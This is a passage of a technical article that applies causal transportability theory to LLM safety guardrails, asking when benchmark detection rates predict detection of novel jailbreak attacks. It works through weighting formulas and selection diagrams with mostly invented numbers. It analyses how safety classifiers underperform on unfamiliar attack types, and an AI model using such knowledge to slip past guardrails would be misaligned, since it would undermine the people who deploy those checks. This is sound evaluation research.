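# Transportability theory for guardrail evaluation: when accuracy on public benchmark prompts predicts accuracy on novel attacks

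## What does it mean to carry a guardrail's score over to new attacks?

A guardrail is a classifier that labels a prompt as harmful or benign before a language model answers it. Developers usually test a guardrail on benchmarks, which are public collections of prompts with known labels, and publish the share it gets right. The people who deploy it care about the prompts that attackers will send to their product in the months ahead. Accuracy on these two sets of prompts can differ widely. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrails on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. The best overall performer, Qwen3Guard-8B, was 91.0% accurate on the public prompts and 33.8% accurate on the new ones.

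Statisticians, computer scientists and epidemiologists developed transportability theory, a part of causal inference, to work out when a result from one population holds in another. Transporting a quantity means inferring it for a population in which nobody has measured it, using measurements from other populations and stated assumptions. For a guardrail, the quantity is an error rate and the populations consist of prompts.

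### Scoring a guardrail

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to build such a classifier. Staff collect thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a written policy, and the classifier learns a boundary from the examples without ever receiving the policy itself. Some newer guardrails, gpt-oss-safeguard among them, take the policy as part of their input. Either way the evaluator ends up with a verdict for each prompt, flag or pass, and can compare it with the label. Suppose a benchmark holds 1,000 prompts and the comparison gives these (invented) counts:

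| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Benign prompts | 30 | 570 | 600 |

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of harmful prompts that the guardrail flags (320 of 400, or 80%). The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of benign prompts that it flags (30 of 600, or 5%). Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the label (890 of 1,000, or 89%). Many papers instead report F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. In the table, precision is 91% and F1 is 85%.

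Accuracy mixes the two rates in proportions that the benchmark's builder chose. If π is the share of harmful prompts in the set, then

accuracy = π × detection rate + (1 − π) × (1 − false alarm rate).

The same guardrail's accuracy drops to 81.5% on a set with 900 harmful and 100 benign prompts, although its detection and false alarm rates are unchanged. On a set containing only attacks, accuracy equals the detection rate. The detection rate is therefore the natural quantity to carry over for a claim about attacks. It should be reported with the false alarm rate, because a guardrail that flags everything detects every attack.

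Both rates depend on a threshold. Most classifiers can give each prompt a score, and the guardrail flags the prompt when its score reaches the chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the term "operating point" for the pair of rates at a fixed threshold.

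Two guardrails that perform similarly at their default thresholds can differ widely at another threshold. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, compared their own classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 14 harm categories, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model that they prompted with the same policy. On user requests, the F1 scores were almost equal, at 88.8% and 88.5%. When they set each threshold to flag at most 5% of the safe requests, their classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. They explain that reasoning models give scores that bunch near 0 and 1, so a stricter threshold discards many correct detections. An accuracy score therefore describes a model at a particular threshold, and any claim based on it should treat a change in either as a different guardrail.

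### Source and target

The source is the population of prompts that a benchmark represents, and the target is the population someone wants to make a claim about. A benchmark is a finite sample, so even a claim about the source requires an inference from the published score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call this inference generalization and give three conditions that together suffice for it: the test items are independent of the model (which rules out training on them), they are drawn independently from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Only the number of items is easy to check. With 400 harmful prompts, a measured detection rate of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points.

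Inference from the source to other data is a separate step, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call extrapolation, and a larger sample from the source does not support it. A novel prompt requires transport only if it came from a different process than the benchmark's prompts; otherwise it still belongs to the source, even if nobody has seen it before. Novel prompts will often come from a different process, given how people build safety benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 test predefined types of risk with predetermined triggers.

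The phrase "novel attacks" leaves open which process generates the attacks. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, defines a population as "a case-generating or inclusion rule, not just a list of cases", and warns that two studies do not share a population just because they use the same noun for it. "Novel attacks" excludes the benchmark's own prompts but gives no rule for deciding which others to count or how often each kind occurs. A detection rate on novel attacks is undefined until someone specifies at least the attackers, the product, the harm policy and the period.

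Attackers differ in skill and patience, so a casual user who copies a jailbreak (a prompt built to get a model past its safety rules) from a public forum sends different prompts from a trained team that can make thousands of attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute recommends that developers who state requirements for their safeguards also name the threat actors they have considered and the assumptions they make. The product also affects the languages, topics and lengths of the prompts and the share that is harmful. Ovalle and colleagues tell users of their classifier to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations, since false alarm rates in production may differ from those the researchers measured.

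The harm policy is easier to overlook because it changes the label but not the prompt. In OpenAI's example, a gaming forum may want to screen posts about cheating in the game, which few other products would treat as a harm. *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that each safety dataset also has its own definition of harm. Ovalle and colleagues had two language models check the requests in public benchmarks against the Iris policy, and both models rejected the original label for 16.0% of them.

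Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, measured how such disagreement affects a score. They had annotators grade 2,000 prompts on five levels of severity, then drew the line between safe and unsafe in three different places. Qwen3Guard did best with the strict line, and its F1 dropped by 19.2% with the loose one, even with its threshold re-tuned for each. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) contains a similar result. The guardrail has a third label, "controversial", which users can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a set of real queries to a chatbot, the largest version has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another public set, strict mode scores higher, with 91.4 against 76.0. The two sets contain different prompts, so policy may not explain the whole reversal. But the model's headline average of 90.0 uses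 the better mode for each benchmark, and an evaluator without labels from the target can't tell which mode that is.

Finally, the description needs a time period, because attacks and guardrail versions both change quickly. A usable target might be all prompts that members of the public send to one bank's English-language assistant between January and June 2027 and that are harmful under the bank's current policy. Nobody can sample from that population yet, but somebody could later measure the guardrail's detection rate on it and compare that with the claimed rate.

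### The clinical parallel

Medicine has worked on this problem for longer. A randomised trial measures a treatment's effect in its participants, but a doctor needs to know the effect in other patients. *Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers' needs* (Lund and Matthews, 2024) discusses a trial of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, for people who have had a heart attack but whose hearts still pump normally. The trial recruits at 43 centres in Sweden, Estonia and New Zealand. It excludes people with conditions such as dementia that could stop them from following the protocol, and people who agree to join trials are generally younger and healthier than those who do not. Lund and Matthews name five parties who might use the result, including a guideline committee, the American public insurer Medicare and a single cardiologist. Each has its own target population, and the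 trial's participants match none of them.

For a guardrail, prompts take the place of participants. The covariates are recorded features of the prompts, such as harm category, attack family, language and length, rather than age and diagnosis. Inclusion in the benchmark corresponds to trial entry. Benchmarks also have eligibility rules and dropouts, because someone had to find or write each prompt, manage to label it, and decide to keep it. The guardrail's vendor, the bank that installs it and the bank's regulator will each want claims about a different population.

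Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting*, distinguish two tasks that older medical papers treated as one. Researchers generalise a result when they drew the study's participants from the target population, and transport it when at least part of that population could never have entered the study. Their worked example compares two chemotherapies for breast cancer and carries the result from a trial that enrolled patients between 2002 and 2010 to women diagnosed between 2018 and 2022. Applying a guardrail's score on this year's benchmark to next year's attacks is also transport, because the benchmark could not have included those attacks. The example also depended heavily on the available records. The trial lacked the status of HER2, an important tumour marker, for 53% of its patients, so the researchers had to merge "unknown" with "negative" before they could compare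 the two groups.

The notation follows the clinical literature, with one addition for the guardrail's verdict:

| Symbol | In guardrail evaluation | In a clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| X | the full text of a prompt | a participant |
| Y | the label under the stated policy: 1 harmful, 0 benign | the outcome, such as death or a second heart attack |
| f(X) | the verdict at a fixed threshold: 1 flag, 0 pass | no counterpart |
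| Z | covariates: recorded features of the prompt | age, diagnosis, country |
| S = 1 | the source, which the benchmark represents | the people who enrolled |
| S = 0 | the target | the patients the doctor will treat |

In these terms, a benchmark estimates the source detection rate, P(f(X) = 1 | Y = 1, S = 1), while the claim is about the target detection rate, P(f(X) = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0). Replacing Y = 1 with Y = 0 gives the false alarm rates. Accuracy is P(f(X) = Y) within each population.

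The empty cell in the table marks where the parallel between trials and guardrails is inexact. A trial transports a treatment effect, E(Y₁ − Y₀ | S = 0), where Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes a patient would have with and without the treatment. Trials randomise because nobody can observe both outcomes for one patient. An evaluator can observe a guardrail's error directly by running the guardrail on a labelled prompt and checking whether it was right, which makes the guardrail problem simpler. It is harder in another respect, because an error rate is a level, while a treatment effect is a difference and can stay the same when the underlying levels change. Webster-Clark and colleagues point out that to transport a difference in risk, researchers need only adjust for variables that change that difference and have a different distribution in the target. An error rate will shift with any feature that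 makes prompts harder to classify and is more common in the target.

A guardrail is closer to a clinical prediction model, a formula that estimates a patient's risk of some disease. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, define transportability for such models as keeping their predictive performance in a separate population. For example, they imagine applying a heart disease model built on adults in Manchester hospitals to patients who visit a family doctor. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, provide the mathematics and also stress that the task differs from transporting treatment effects. They call a covariate with which a model's error varies a "prediction error modifier" (error modifier for short). Under conditions on how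 the two populations relate, their method recovers the model's error in the target population from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The method doesn't require an accurate model, so a poor guardrail's error rate can carry over as reliably as an excellent guardrail's.

Their set-up requires a sample of covariates from the target. A bank with logs of last month's prompts has one. No such sample exists for attacks that nobody has written yet, so the evaluator has to assume both the mix of attack families and the error rate within each. Attackers can also change their prompts in response to the guardrail, which has no equivalent in a heart drug trial.

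### Level, ranking and minimum

People who cite a benchmark score for new attacks may mean any of three things. The first is that the detection rate will stay about the same, so a guardrail that detects about 80% of benchmark attacks will also detect about 80% of new ones. The second is that the ranking will hold, so if guardrail A beats guardrail B on the benchmark, it will also beat it on new attacks. The third is that the detection rate on new attacks will stay above a minimum, such as 70%, which is often all a buyer or regulator needs.

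One of these claims can fail while another holds. Suppose A detects 90% of attacks on the benchmark and B detects 80%, but they detect only 60% and 50% in the target. The ranking has carried over, but the levels have dropped and both guardrails miss the 70% minimum. If A instead goes from 90% to 86% and B from 88% to 87%, the levels roughly hold and both guardrails meet the minimum, but B now ranks above A.

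The level claim requires the most information: the error rate for every kind of prompt in the target, and the proportions in which those kinds occur. A ranking requires less, because a change that makes prompts equally harder for all guardrails cancels out of the comparison. A treatment effect is similar in this respect, but here an evaluator has the advantage of being able to run every prompt through both guardrails. There is some encouraging evidence from image classification. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original recipe, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their order. However, those photographs came from web searches, and nobody had chosen them to defeat a particular model. Attackers do choose prompts to defeat a particular guardrail, and the effect of a family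 of attacks that exploits a weakness of A alone would not cancel out.

A claim that a guardrail meets a minimum rate is absolute, like a claim about its exact rate, but it only requires the true rate to be above the minimum. A cautious lower bound can therefore be enough, even if the evaluator's estimate of the exact rate is quite wrong. The bound has to hold for the mix of attacks in the target, even if that mix leans heavily toward the guardrail's weakest category. A ranking can't show that a guardrail meets the minimum, since the best of ten guardrails may still fall short.

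Where to set the threshold depends on the consequences as well as the detection rate. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat moving from performance to a decision as an inference with its own conditions, one of which is that the decision rule reflects what the outcomes are worth. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, would permit reliance on a system only within the scope that the evidence supports. How often harmful prompts arrive matters too. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate on a benchmark by the prevalence of that kind of prompt in real use. In their example, the language model Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of benchmark prompts about hate and toxicity. Such prompts made up about 1.4 in every 1,000 real queries, so the model would fail on roughly seven per 100,000 queries. If those prompts were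 a hundred times as common on another product, the same refusal rate would mean about 700 failures per 100,000.

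## Under what conditions does the theory allow the score to be carried over?

Even a perfect benchmark score does not by itself support a claim about another population of prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that a test that finds no harm supports no conclusion about deployment without a "linking assumption" that connects the two sets of prompts. Transportability theory uses two such assumptions, conditional exchangeability and overlap. If both hold, an evaluator can calculate the error rate on the target population from labelled benchmark prompts and the target population's mix of covariates.

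### The two conditions

Steingrimsson and colleagues state the conditions for a model that predicts an outcome Y from covariates Z, such as a patient's age and smoking history. Conditional exchangeability means that, for every value z that occurs in the target,

P(Y | Z = z, S = 1) = P(Y | Z = z, S = 0).

Patients with the same age and smoking history then have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations, although one population may contain far more elderly smokers. Overlap means that, for every z that occurs in the target,

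P(S = 1 | Z = z) > 0.

Overlap requires that every kind of patient in the target had some chance of appearing in the source. The source can include kinds of patients that the target lacks. The condition applies to the population being sampled, not to the particular sample. If a benchmark missed a rare kind of attack by bad luck, a larger sample would correct that, but no sample size will help if the builders' rules excluded that kind of attack.

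Guardrails complicate the first condition. A medical model of this sort computes its prediction from Z, so patients with the same Z get the same prediction and only their outcomes vary. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, let the model use only some of the covariates in Z, and the same reasoning applies. A guardrail uses more than Z. It processes the full text X, while Z records a few features of that text, so two prompts can share every recorded covariate and still get different verdicts. The condition therefore has to cover the verdict as well as the label: within each stratum, the pair (Y, f(X)) must have the same distribution in source and target. For the detection rate alone, a weaker version is enough:

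P(f(X) = 1 | Y = 1, Z = z, S = 1) = P(f(X) = 1 | Y = 1, Z = z, S = 0).

In other words, the guardrail catches the same share of the harmful prompts in a stratum, whichever population they come from.

In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) evaluate language models this way. The outcome is whether a model answered an item correctly, and the strata are groups such as maths problems of equal difficulty. To predict a deployment score, they assume that the mix of strata changes but the distribution of outcomes within each stratum does not, and that every stratum found in deployment also occurs in the benchmark. Their experiments, on eight benchmarks, test only the scores within strata, so only the theory supports the predicted deployment score.

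### Two formulas for the target error

Let the loss L be 1 if the guardrail's verdict on a prompt is wrong and 0 if it is right, so that the average of L over a population is the error rate. The evaluator wants the error rate in the target, E[L | S = 0], but has labels only from the source. Those labels give the error rate in each stratum z of the source, ℓ(z) = E[L | Z = z, S = 1].

The derivation starts by splitting the target into strata. The overall error rate is the average of the stratum error rates, each counted in proportion to the stratum's share of the target:

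E[L | S = 0] = Σ P(Z = z | S = 0) × E[L | Z = z, S = 0].

This is true of any population. The stratum error rates on the right are unknown, because they belong to the target. Conditional exchangeability allows the evaluator to replace each of them with ℓ(z), and overlap guarantees that ℓ(z) exists for every stratum in the sum. The result is the first formula:

**E[L | S = 0] = Σ P(Z = z | S = 0) × ℓ(z).**

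It averages the source's stratum losses over the target's covariates. To reach the second formula, multiply and divide each term by the stratum's share of the source:

E[L | S = 0] = Σ P(Z = z | S = 1) × w(z) × ℓ(z), where w(z) = P(Z = z | S = 0) / P(Z = z | S = 1).

The sum is now an average over the source in which each prompt has a weight w(z), so

**E[L | S = 0] = E[w(Z) × L | S = 1].**

A stratum twice as common in the target as in the source gets a weight of 2, and a stratum absent from the target gets a weight of 0. With continuous covariates, integrals replace the sums and densities replace the shares.

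Steingrimsson and colleagues write the weight in a different form, which comes from applying Bayes' rule to both shares:

w(z) = [P(S = 0 | Z = z) / P(S = 1 | Z = z)] × [P(S = 1) / P(S = 0)].

The first factor is the inverse odds of source membership, which are the odds that a prompt with covariates z, drawn from a mix of source and target prompts, came from the target. The second factor is the same for every prompt. This form is useful when there are many covariates, because predicting which population a prompt came from is an ordinary classification task, whereas estimating densities directly is difficult. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) applies weighting to coding prompts. It predicts a language model's score on a new benchmark by reweighting the model's results on an older one, using weights calculated from numerical representations of the prompts.

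### From 84% to 56.5%

Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 attacks of two kinds. Direct requests ask openly for something harmful, and professionally framed requests present the same sort of demand as part of someone's job. The numbers are invented:

| | Direct requests | Professionally framed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the benchmark's attacks | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the target's attacks | 30% | 70% |
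| Detection rate | 95% | 40% |
| Weight | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 | 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5 |

The source detection rate is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 40% = 84%. Every prompt here is harmful, so the only possible error is a miss, and the formulas work equally well for detections. Assume that framing is the only covariate needed for exchangeability. The first formula keeps the two detection rates and changes the shares:

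0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 40% = 28.5% + 28% = 56.5%.

The second formula applies a weight to each benchmark prompt. The guardrail caught 760 of the 800 direct requests and 80 of the 200 professionally framed ones. The weighted detections total 760 × 0.375 + 80 × 3.5 = 285 + 280 = 565. The weights of all 1,000 prompts add up to 800 × 0.375 + 200 × 3.5 = 1,000, so the weighted detection rate is again 56.5%.

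An evaluator with a sample of the target's attacks can get the same weights from the inverse odds. If the sample has 200 attacks in the target's proportions, 60 are direct and 140 are professionally framed. When the sample is pooled with the benchmark, the inverse odds are 60/800 = 0.075 for direct requests and 140/200 = 0.7 for professionally framed ones. Multiplying both by 1,000/200, the ratio of the sample sizes, gives 0.375 and 3.5. A target sample ten times as large would multiply the odds by ten and divide the multiplier by ten, so the weights would stay the same. Steingrimsson and colleagues prove more generally that when researchers sample the two populations separately, the unknown sampling fractions change the odds only by a constant factor.

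The target shares in this calculation are shares of harmful prompts. The evaluator cannot get them from a bank's unlabelled logs, which mix attacks with innocent questions. The evaluator could instead apply the formulas to all prompts, estimate the share of the target that is both harmful and flagged, and divide it by the estimated share that is harmful. But this also assumes that each stratum contains the same proportion of harmful prompts in the benchmark as in the target. Benchmark builders choose that proportion, so there is little reason to expect a match.

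### Error modifiers

The guardrail in the example detects each kind of attack as well in the target as on the benchmark. Its overall detection rate drops by 27.5 points because professionally framed requests are harder for it to detect and are more common in the target. With two strata, the drop is the change in the share of these requests multiplied by the gap between the detection rates for the two kinds of attack, or 0.50 × 55 points, so there would be no drop if either factor were zero.

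Framing is an error modifier here because the expected loss in the source, E[L | Z = z, S = 1], varies with it. Whether a feature is an error modifier depends on the model and the measure of error. Framing may matter for one guardrail but not another, and prompt length might affect false alarms but not detections. Since the definition involves only the source, an evaluator can look for error modifiers using benchmark labels alone, if the benchmark records the relevant features.

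A positive medical test is more likely to be correct where the disease is common than where it is rare. The usual correction for this assumes that the test's sensitivity (its detection rate) and specificity (one minus its false alarm rate) stay fixed. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) argues that neither rate is an intrinsic property of the test, because both depend on what causes the disease in a given population. A genetic marker for breast cancer, for example, misses cancers that arise in people without the mutation. In the paper's numerical example, the marker and the other causes all become more common, and sensitivity rises from 40.0% to 42.9% while specificity falls from 88.2% to 82.4%. A guardrail's detection rate likewise depends on the kinds of attacks it receives, so correcting for the share of harmful prompts does not account for a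 change in the kinds of attacks.

Unrecorded error modifiers are a bigger problem because they can violate conditional exchangeability. Suppose the benchmark has equal numbers of short and long professionally framed requests, and the guardrail catches 60% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones, which averages to the 40% detection rate for that stratum. If 90% of the target's professionally framed requests are long, the stratum's detection rate in the target is 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 20% = 24%. The true overall rate is then 45.3%, but both formulas still give 56.5%. The evaluator could fix the estimate by recording length and splitting the stratum, but would need to know that length matters.

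*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in clinical trials. Within a stratum, the error from an unrecorded variable depends on how strongly the variable modifies the result and how much its distribution differs between the populations. The paper adds that researchers can't test exchangeability with the data these methods use, since the target sample has no outcome data, and that exchangeability can fail even with rich covariates. Two other reasons trial results may not carry over have close parallels for guardrails. The treatment patients get in routine care may differ from the one in the trial, just as an installed guardrail may differ from the tested version. Patients' outcomes can also depend on how others in their community are treated, and attackers can similarly learn from each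 other's attempts.

When exchangeability fails, the source labels and target covariates no longer determine a single value for target performance. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026) classifies existing methods by whether they give a single value. Methods that assume equal conditional distributions, or some other specified form of shift, do. A method that lets the outcome distributions differ gives a separate value for each size of difference the researcher is willing to assume.

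### Why the guardrail need not be correct

The two formulas hold even if the guardrail is not correctly specified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true average outcome for every combination of covariates. Few prediction models are correctly specified, and a guardrail that misses 60% of one kind of attack is far from it. The formulas still hold because the derivation treats the loss as a number measured on each prompt, without assuming that the number is small or that the guardrail's verdicts follow the true pattern of harm. The relationship between covariates and errors can take any form, but it must be the same in the two populations.

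Steingrimsson and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data. The outcome followed a curve and became more variable at high values of the covariate, which were more common in the target. They fitted one model that included the curve and another that wrongly assumed a straight line, then measured each model's mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual outcomes. These are the averages over 10,000 runs with ordinary, unweighted fitting:

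| Model | True error in the target | Estimate from the raw source data | Estimate after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct curve | 45.8 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| Straight line | 66.3 | 34.5 | 66.3 |

The raw source estimate was about half the true error for both models, so even the correct model got a misleading score. Weighting recovered the true error for both, but the researchers had generated the data themselves and could give the weights the right mathematical form. With real prompts, the evaluator has to estimate either the weights or the stratum errors, and a mistake in that estimate will bias the result even for an excellent guardrail.

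The formulas still require test prompts that the guardrail was not trained on. If it was trained on the benchmark, the measured stratum errors may be too low, and the formulas will carry that bias into the target estimate.

### Equal averages are not enough

A weaker form of exchangeability requires only that the average outcome in each stratum be the same in both populations: E[Y | Z = z, S = 1] = E[Y | Z = z, S = 0]. This is enough to carry over the predictions of a correctly specified model, since those predictions are averages, but not the model's error, which also depends on how much outcomes vary around the average.

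Suppose a guardrail predicts severity on a scale from 1 to 5. In one stratum, all the source prompts have severity 3, while half of the target prompts have severity 1 and half have severity 5. The average is 3 in both populations. If the guardrail always predicts 3, its mean squared error in this stratum is 0 in the source and 4 in the target. Reweighting the strata cannot correct this, because the difference lies inside the stratum. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) assumes equal conditional distributions for a similar reason, since its method is meant to transport general quantities as well as the average outcome.

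Steingrimsson and colleagues note that the distinction between equal averages and equal distributions disappears for binary outcomes. If Y can only be 0 or 1, its average is the probability of a 1, which determines the whole distribution. A guardrail's labels are usually binary, so equal proportions of harmful prompts in each stratum would be enough if the verdict depended only on Z. But suppose half the prompts in a stratum are harmful in both populations, and the guardrail detects 95% of the harmful ones in the source and 40% in the target. The error rates then differ even though the labels have the same distribution. The average loss in each stratum therefore has to match. With a loss of 0 or 1, this average is the stratum's error rate, and for a claim about attacks it is the detection rate among the stratum's harmful prompts.

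### Origins in clinical trials

The first formula is an old idea in survey research, where it is called post-stratification. Stuart, Cole and colleagues (2010), in *The use of propensity scores to assess the generalizability of results*, give the simplest case, in which a trial has 20% men and 80% women but the target population is evenly split. Researchers estimate the treatment's effect separately for men and women, then average the two estimates with equal weight. This becomes impractical with many covariates, because the number of strata multiplies. Stuart and colleagues therefore model each subject's probability of being in the trial and use it to weight participants and to measure how far the trial differs from the population. They applied this approach to a behaviour programme that researchers had tested in 37 Maryland elementary schools and wanted to assess for the whole state.

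Cole and Stuart (2010), in *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*, applied a model-based version to an HIV trial that in 1996 randomly assigned 1,156 American adults to a highly active drug combination or a largely ineffective one. The target population was everyone in the United States infected with HIV in 2006. The benefit carried over but was 12% smaller than in the trial, assuming that the researchers had measured and correctly modelled the factors that influenced both selection into the trial and the size of the benefit. This assumption is the trial version of conditional exchangeability, and Stuart and colleagues consider it arguably the hardest of their assumptions to meet.

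*Generalizing causal inferences from individuals in randomized trials to all trial-eligible individuals* (2017) separates the conditions that make a trial valid for its own participants from the additional ones for a wider population. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, list five conditions in all. Only the last two are necessary for a guardrail's error rate:

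| Condition for a trial | Is it needed for a guardrail's error rate? |
|---|---|
| Consistency: the observed outcome is the one the patient would have under the treatment received | No, because the label does not depend on a treatment |
| Exchangeability between the treatment groups within the trial | No, because there are no treatment groups |
| A positive probability of receiving each treatment | No, for the same reason |
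| Conditional exchangeability between trial and target | Yes, for verdict and label together |
| A positive probability of taking part in the trial | Yes, as overlap |

The first three conditions link observed outcomes to the outcomes patients would have had under another treatment, a link that is unnecessary for a guardrail's errors. But the part of the consistency condition that Dahabreh and colleagues use to rule out Hawthorne effects, in which people behave differently because they are in a study, still applies. A guardrail trained on the benchmark has a similar problem, because a prompt's inclusion in the benchmark changes the guardrail's verdict on it.

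The treatment conditions apply again if an action taken after the prediction can change the outcome. In *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025) aim to predict heart disease risk for people who take no statins, using data in which some people started taking them. They have to assume that, among people with the same covariates, those who took statins would otherwise have had the same risk as those who did not. Guardrail evaluation would face this difficulty if Y meant harm caused by the language model's answer, because the guardrail blocks some prompts and nobody can observe what harm an answer to them would have caused. Labelling the prompt itself under a written policy avoids the problem.

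The remaining conditions are the difficult ones. Dahabreh and colleagues call exchangeability between trial and target "a strong and untestable assumption" and say that overlap can be hard to verify. An error rate is a level, not a difference, so the rate itself has to be the same for benchmark prompts and novel attacks within each stratum.

Under their analysis, a trial can inform decisions about people whom its rules excluded only if the excluding variable is unnecessary for exchangeability. For example, a trial confined to one region can support a claim about another if location makes no difference to the outcome once researchers account for the other covariates. For next year's attacks, the excluding variable is the date. Including the date in Z would violate overlap, because no benchmark prompt comes from next year. A claim about those attacks must therefore leave the date out and assume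 that, within every stratum, the guardrail detects them as often as this year's.

### When the raw score carries over unchanged

If conditional exchangeability and overlap hold, the gap between the two error rates is

E[L | S = 0] − E[L | S = 1] = Σ [P(Z = z | S = 0) − P(Z = z | S = 1)] × ℓ(z).

The raw score needs no adjustment when this sum is zero, which happens if every error modifier has the same distribution in the source and the target. Other covariates can differ by any amount. For example, if a guardrail handles banking and travel prompts equally well, a benchmark full of travel prompts can still give the right error rate for a bank, provided that the features that affect the guardrail's errors occur in the same proportions in the benchmark and in the bank's prompts.

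In the trial literature, Stuart and colleagues likewise observe that the average effect in a trial equals the average effect in the population if the treatment works equally well for everyone. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* attributes the difference between the two averages to effect modifiers that are distributed differently in the trial and the population. A guardrail with the same error rate in every stratum has no error modifiers among the recorded covariates, so a change in the mix of those covariates cannot affect its score. This holds whether the guardrail flags half of all prompts at random or is right 99% of the time in every stratum.

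A visible difference between a benchmark and real traffic therefore puts the raw score at risk only if the guardrail's errors vary with whatever separates the two. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. Because those queries were ordinary traffic, the comparison doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks.

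For the raw score to carry over, the error modifiers must have the same joint distribution in source and target. Matching them one at a time is not enough, because guardrails may fail on particular combinations. Suppose that in both source and target, half the attacks are professionally framed and half are in a language other than English. The guardrail detects 30% of the attacks with both features and 90% of all others. If 10% of the source's attacks have both features, the source detection rate is 84%. If 40% of the target's attacks have both, the target rate is 66%, although each feature on its own is equally common in source and target.

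## Which differences between a benchmark and real attacks can be adjusted for?

Conditional exchangeability requires each stratum to behave the same way in the source and target populations, but the definition does not help an evaluator choose the strata. The right choice depends on why the two populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, represent those reasons in a selection diagram, which an evaluator can use to determine whether an adjustment exists and which covariates it needs.

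### Selection diagrams

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Each variable's mechanism is the rule that produces its value from its direct causes and from unrecorded factors. A selection diagram adds selection nodes, usually drawn as squares, that point to each variable whose mechanism or distribution of unrecorded factors may differ between the two populations.

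If no selection node points to a variable, the researcher is assuming that its mechanism is the same in both populations. If a selection node pointed to every variable, the populations would have no mechanism in common, and nothing learned in one would apply to the other.

Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of researchers who want to apply the result of a Los Angeles trial to New York, where people are older on average. If only the age distribution differs, they can take the treatment's effect in each age group from Los Angeles and average those effects over New York's ages. Now suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency is related to age, doesn't influence the treatment or the outcome, and differs between the cities. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but learn language skills earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If New Yorkers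 are older, it may not. The recorded data can look identical in both situations, so Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is "a causal, not statistical notion".

### The separation test

An adjustment for a set of covariates Z is valid if Z separates the selection nodes from the outcome, meaning that Z blocks every path between them. A path is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point. It is blocked in either of these situations:

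- The path passes through a variable in Z, and at least one of the path's arrows leads out of that variable.
- Two arrows on the path meet head-on at a variable, and neither that variable nor anything it affects is in Z.

Pearl and Bareinboim call a set that passes this test S-admissible, and the reweighting formula follows for any such set. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) treats S-admissibility as another name for conditional exchangeability. In its example, which applies a Finnish study's result to the United States, the set is high blood pressure and a gene variant, APOE-ε4.

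When studying a treatment effect, researchers first delete all arrows into the treatment from the selection diagram, because a trial assigns the treatment at random. A guardrail's error rate involves no treatment, so this step is unnecessary. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) uses selection diagrams without this step to study the average error of a fixed classifier.

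Prompt length can mislead an evaluator just as language proficiency can mislead a medical researcher. Suppose (with invented numbers) that half of a benchmark's attacks are role-play and half are direct requests. The guardrail detects 50% of the role-play attacks and 90% of the direct requests, whatever their length. Long prompts make up 80% of the role-play attacks and 20% of the direct requests. The benchmark records length but not attack type, so the evaluator sees detection rates of 58% on long attacks, 82% on short ones and 70% overall. In the target population, 80% of attacks are long. Reweighting by length gives an estimated detection rate of 0.80 × 58% + 0.20 × 82% = 62.8%.

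That estimate is wrong under either of two simple explanations for the extra length:

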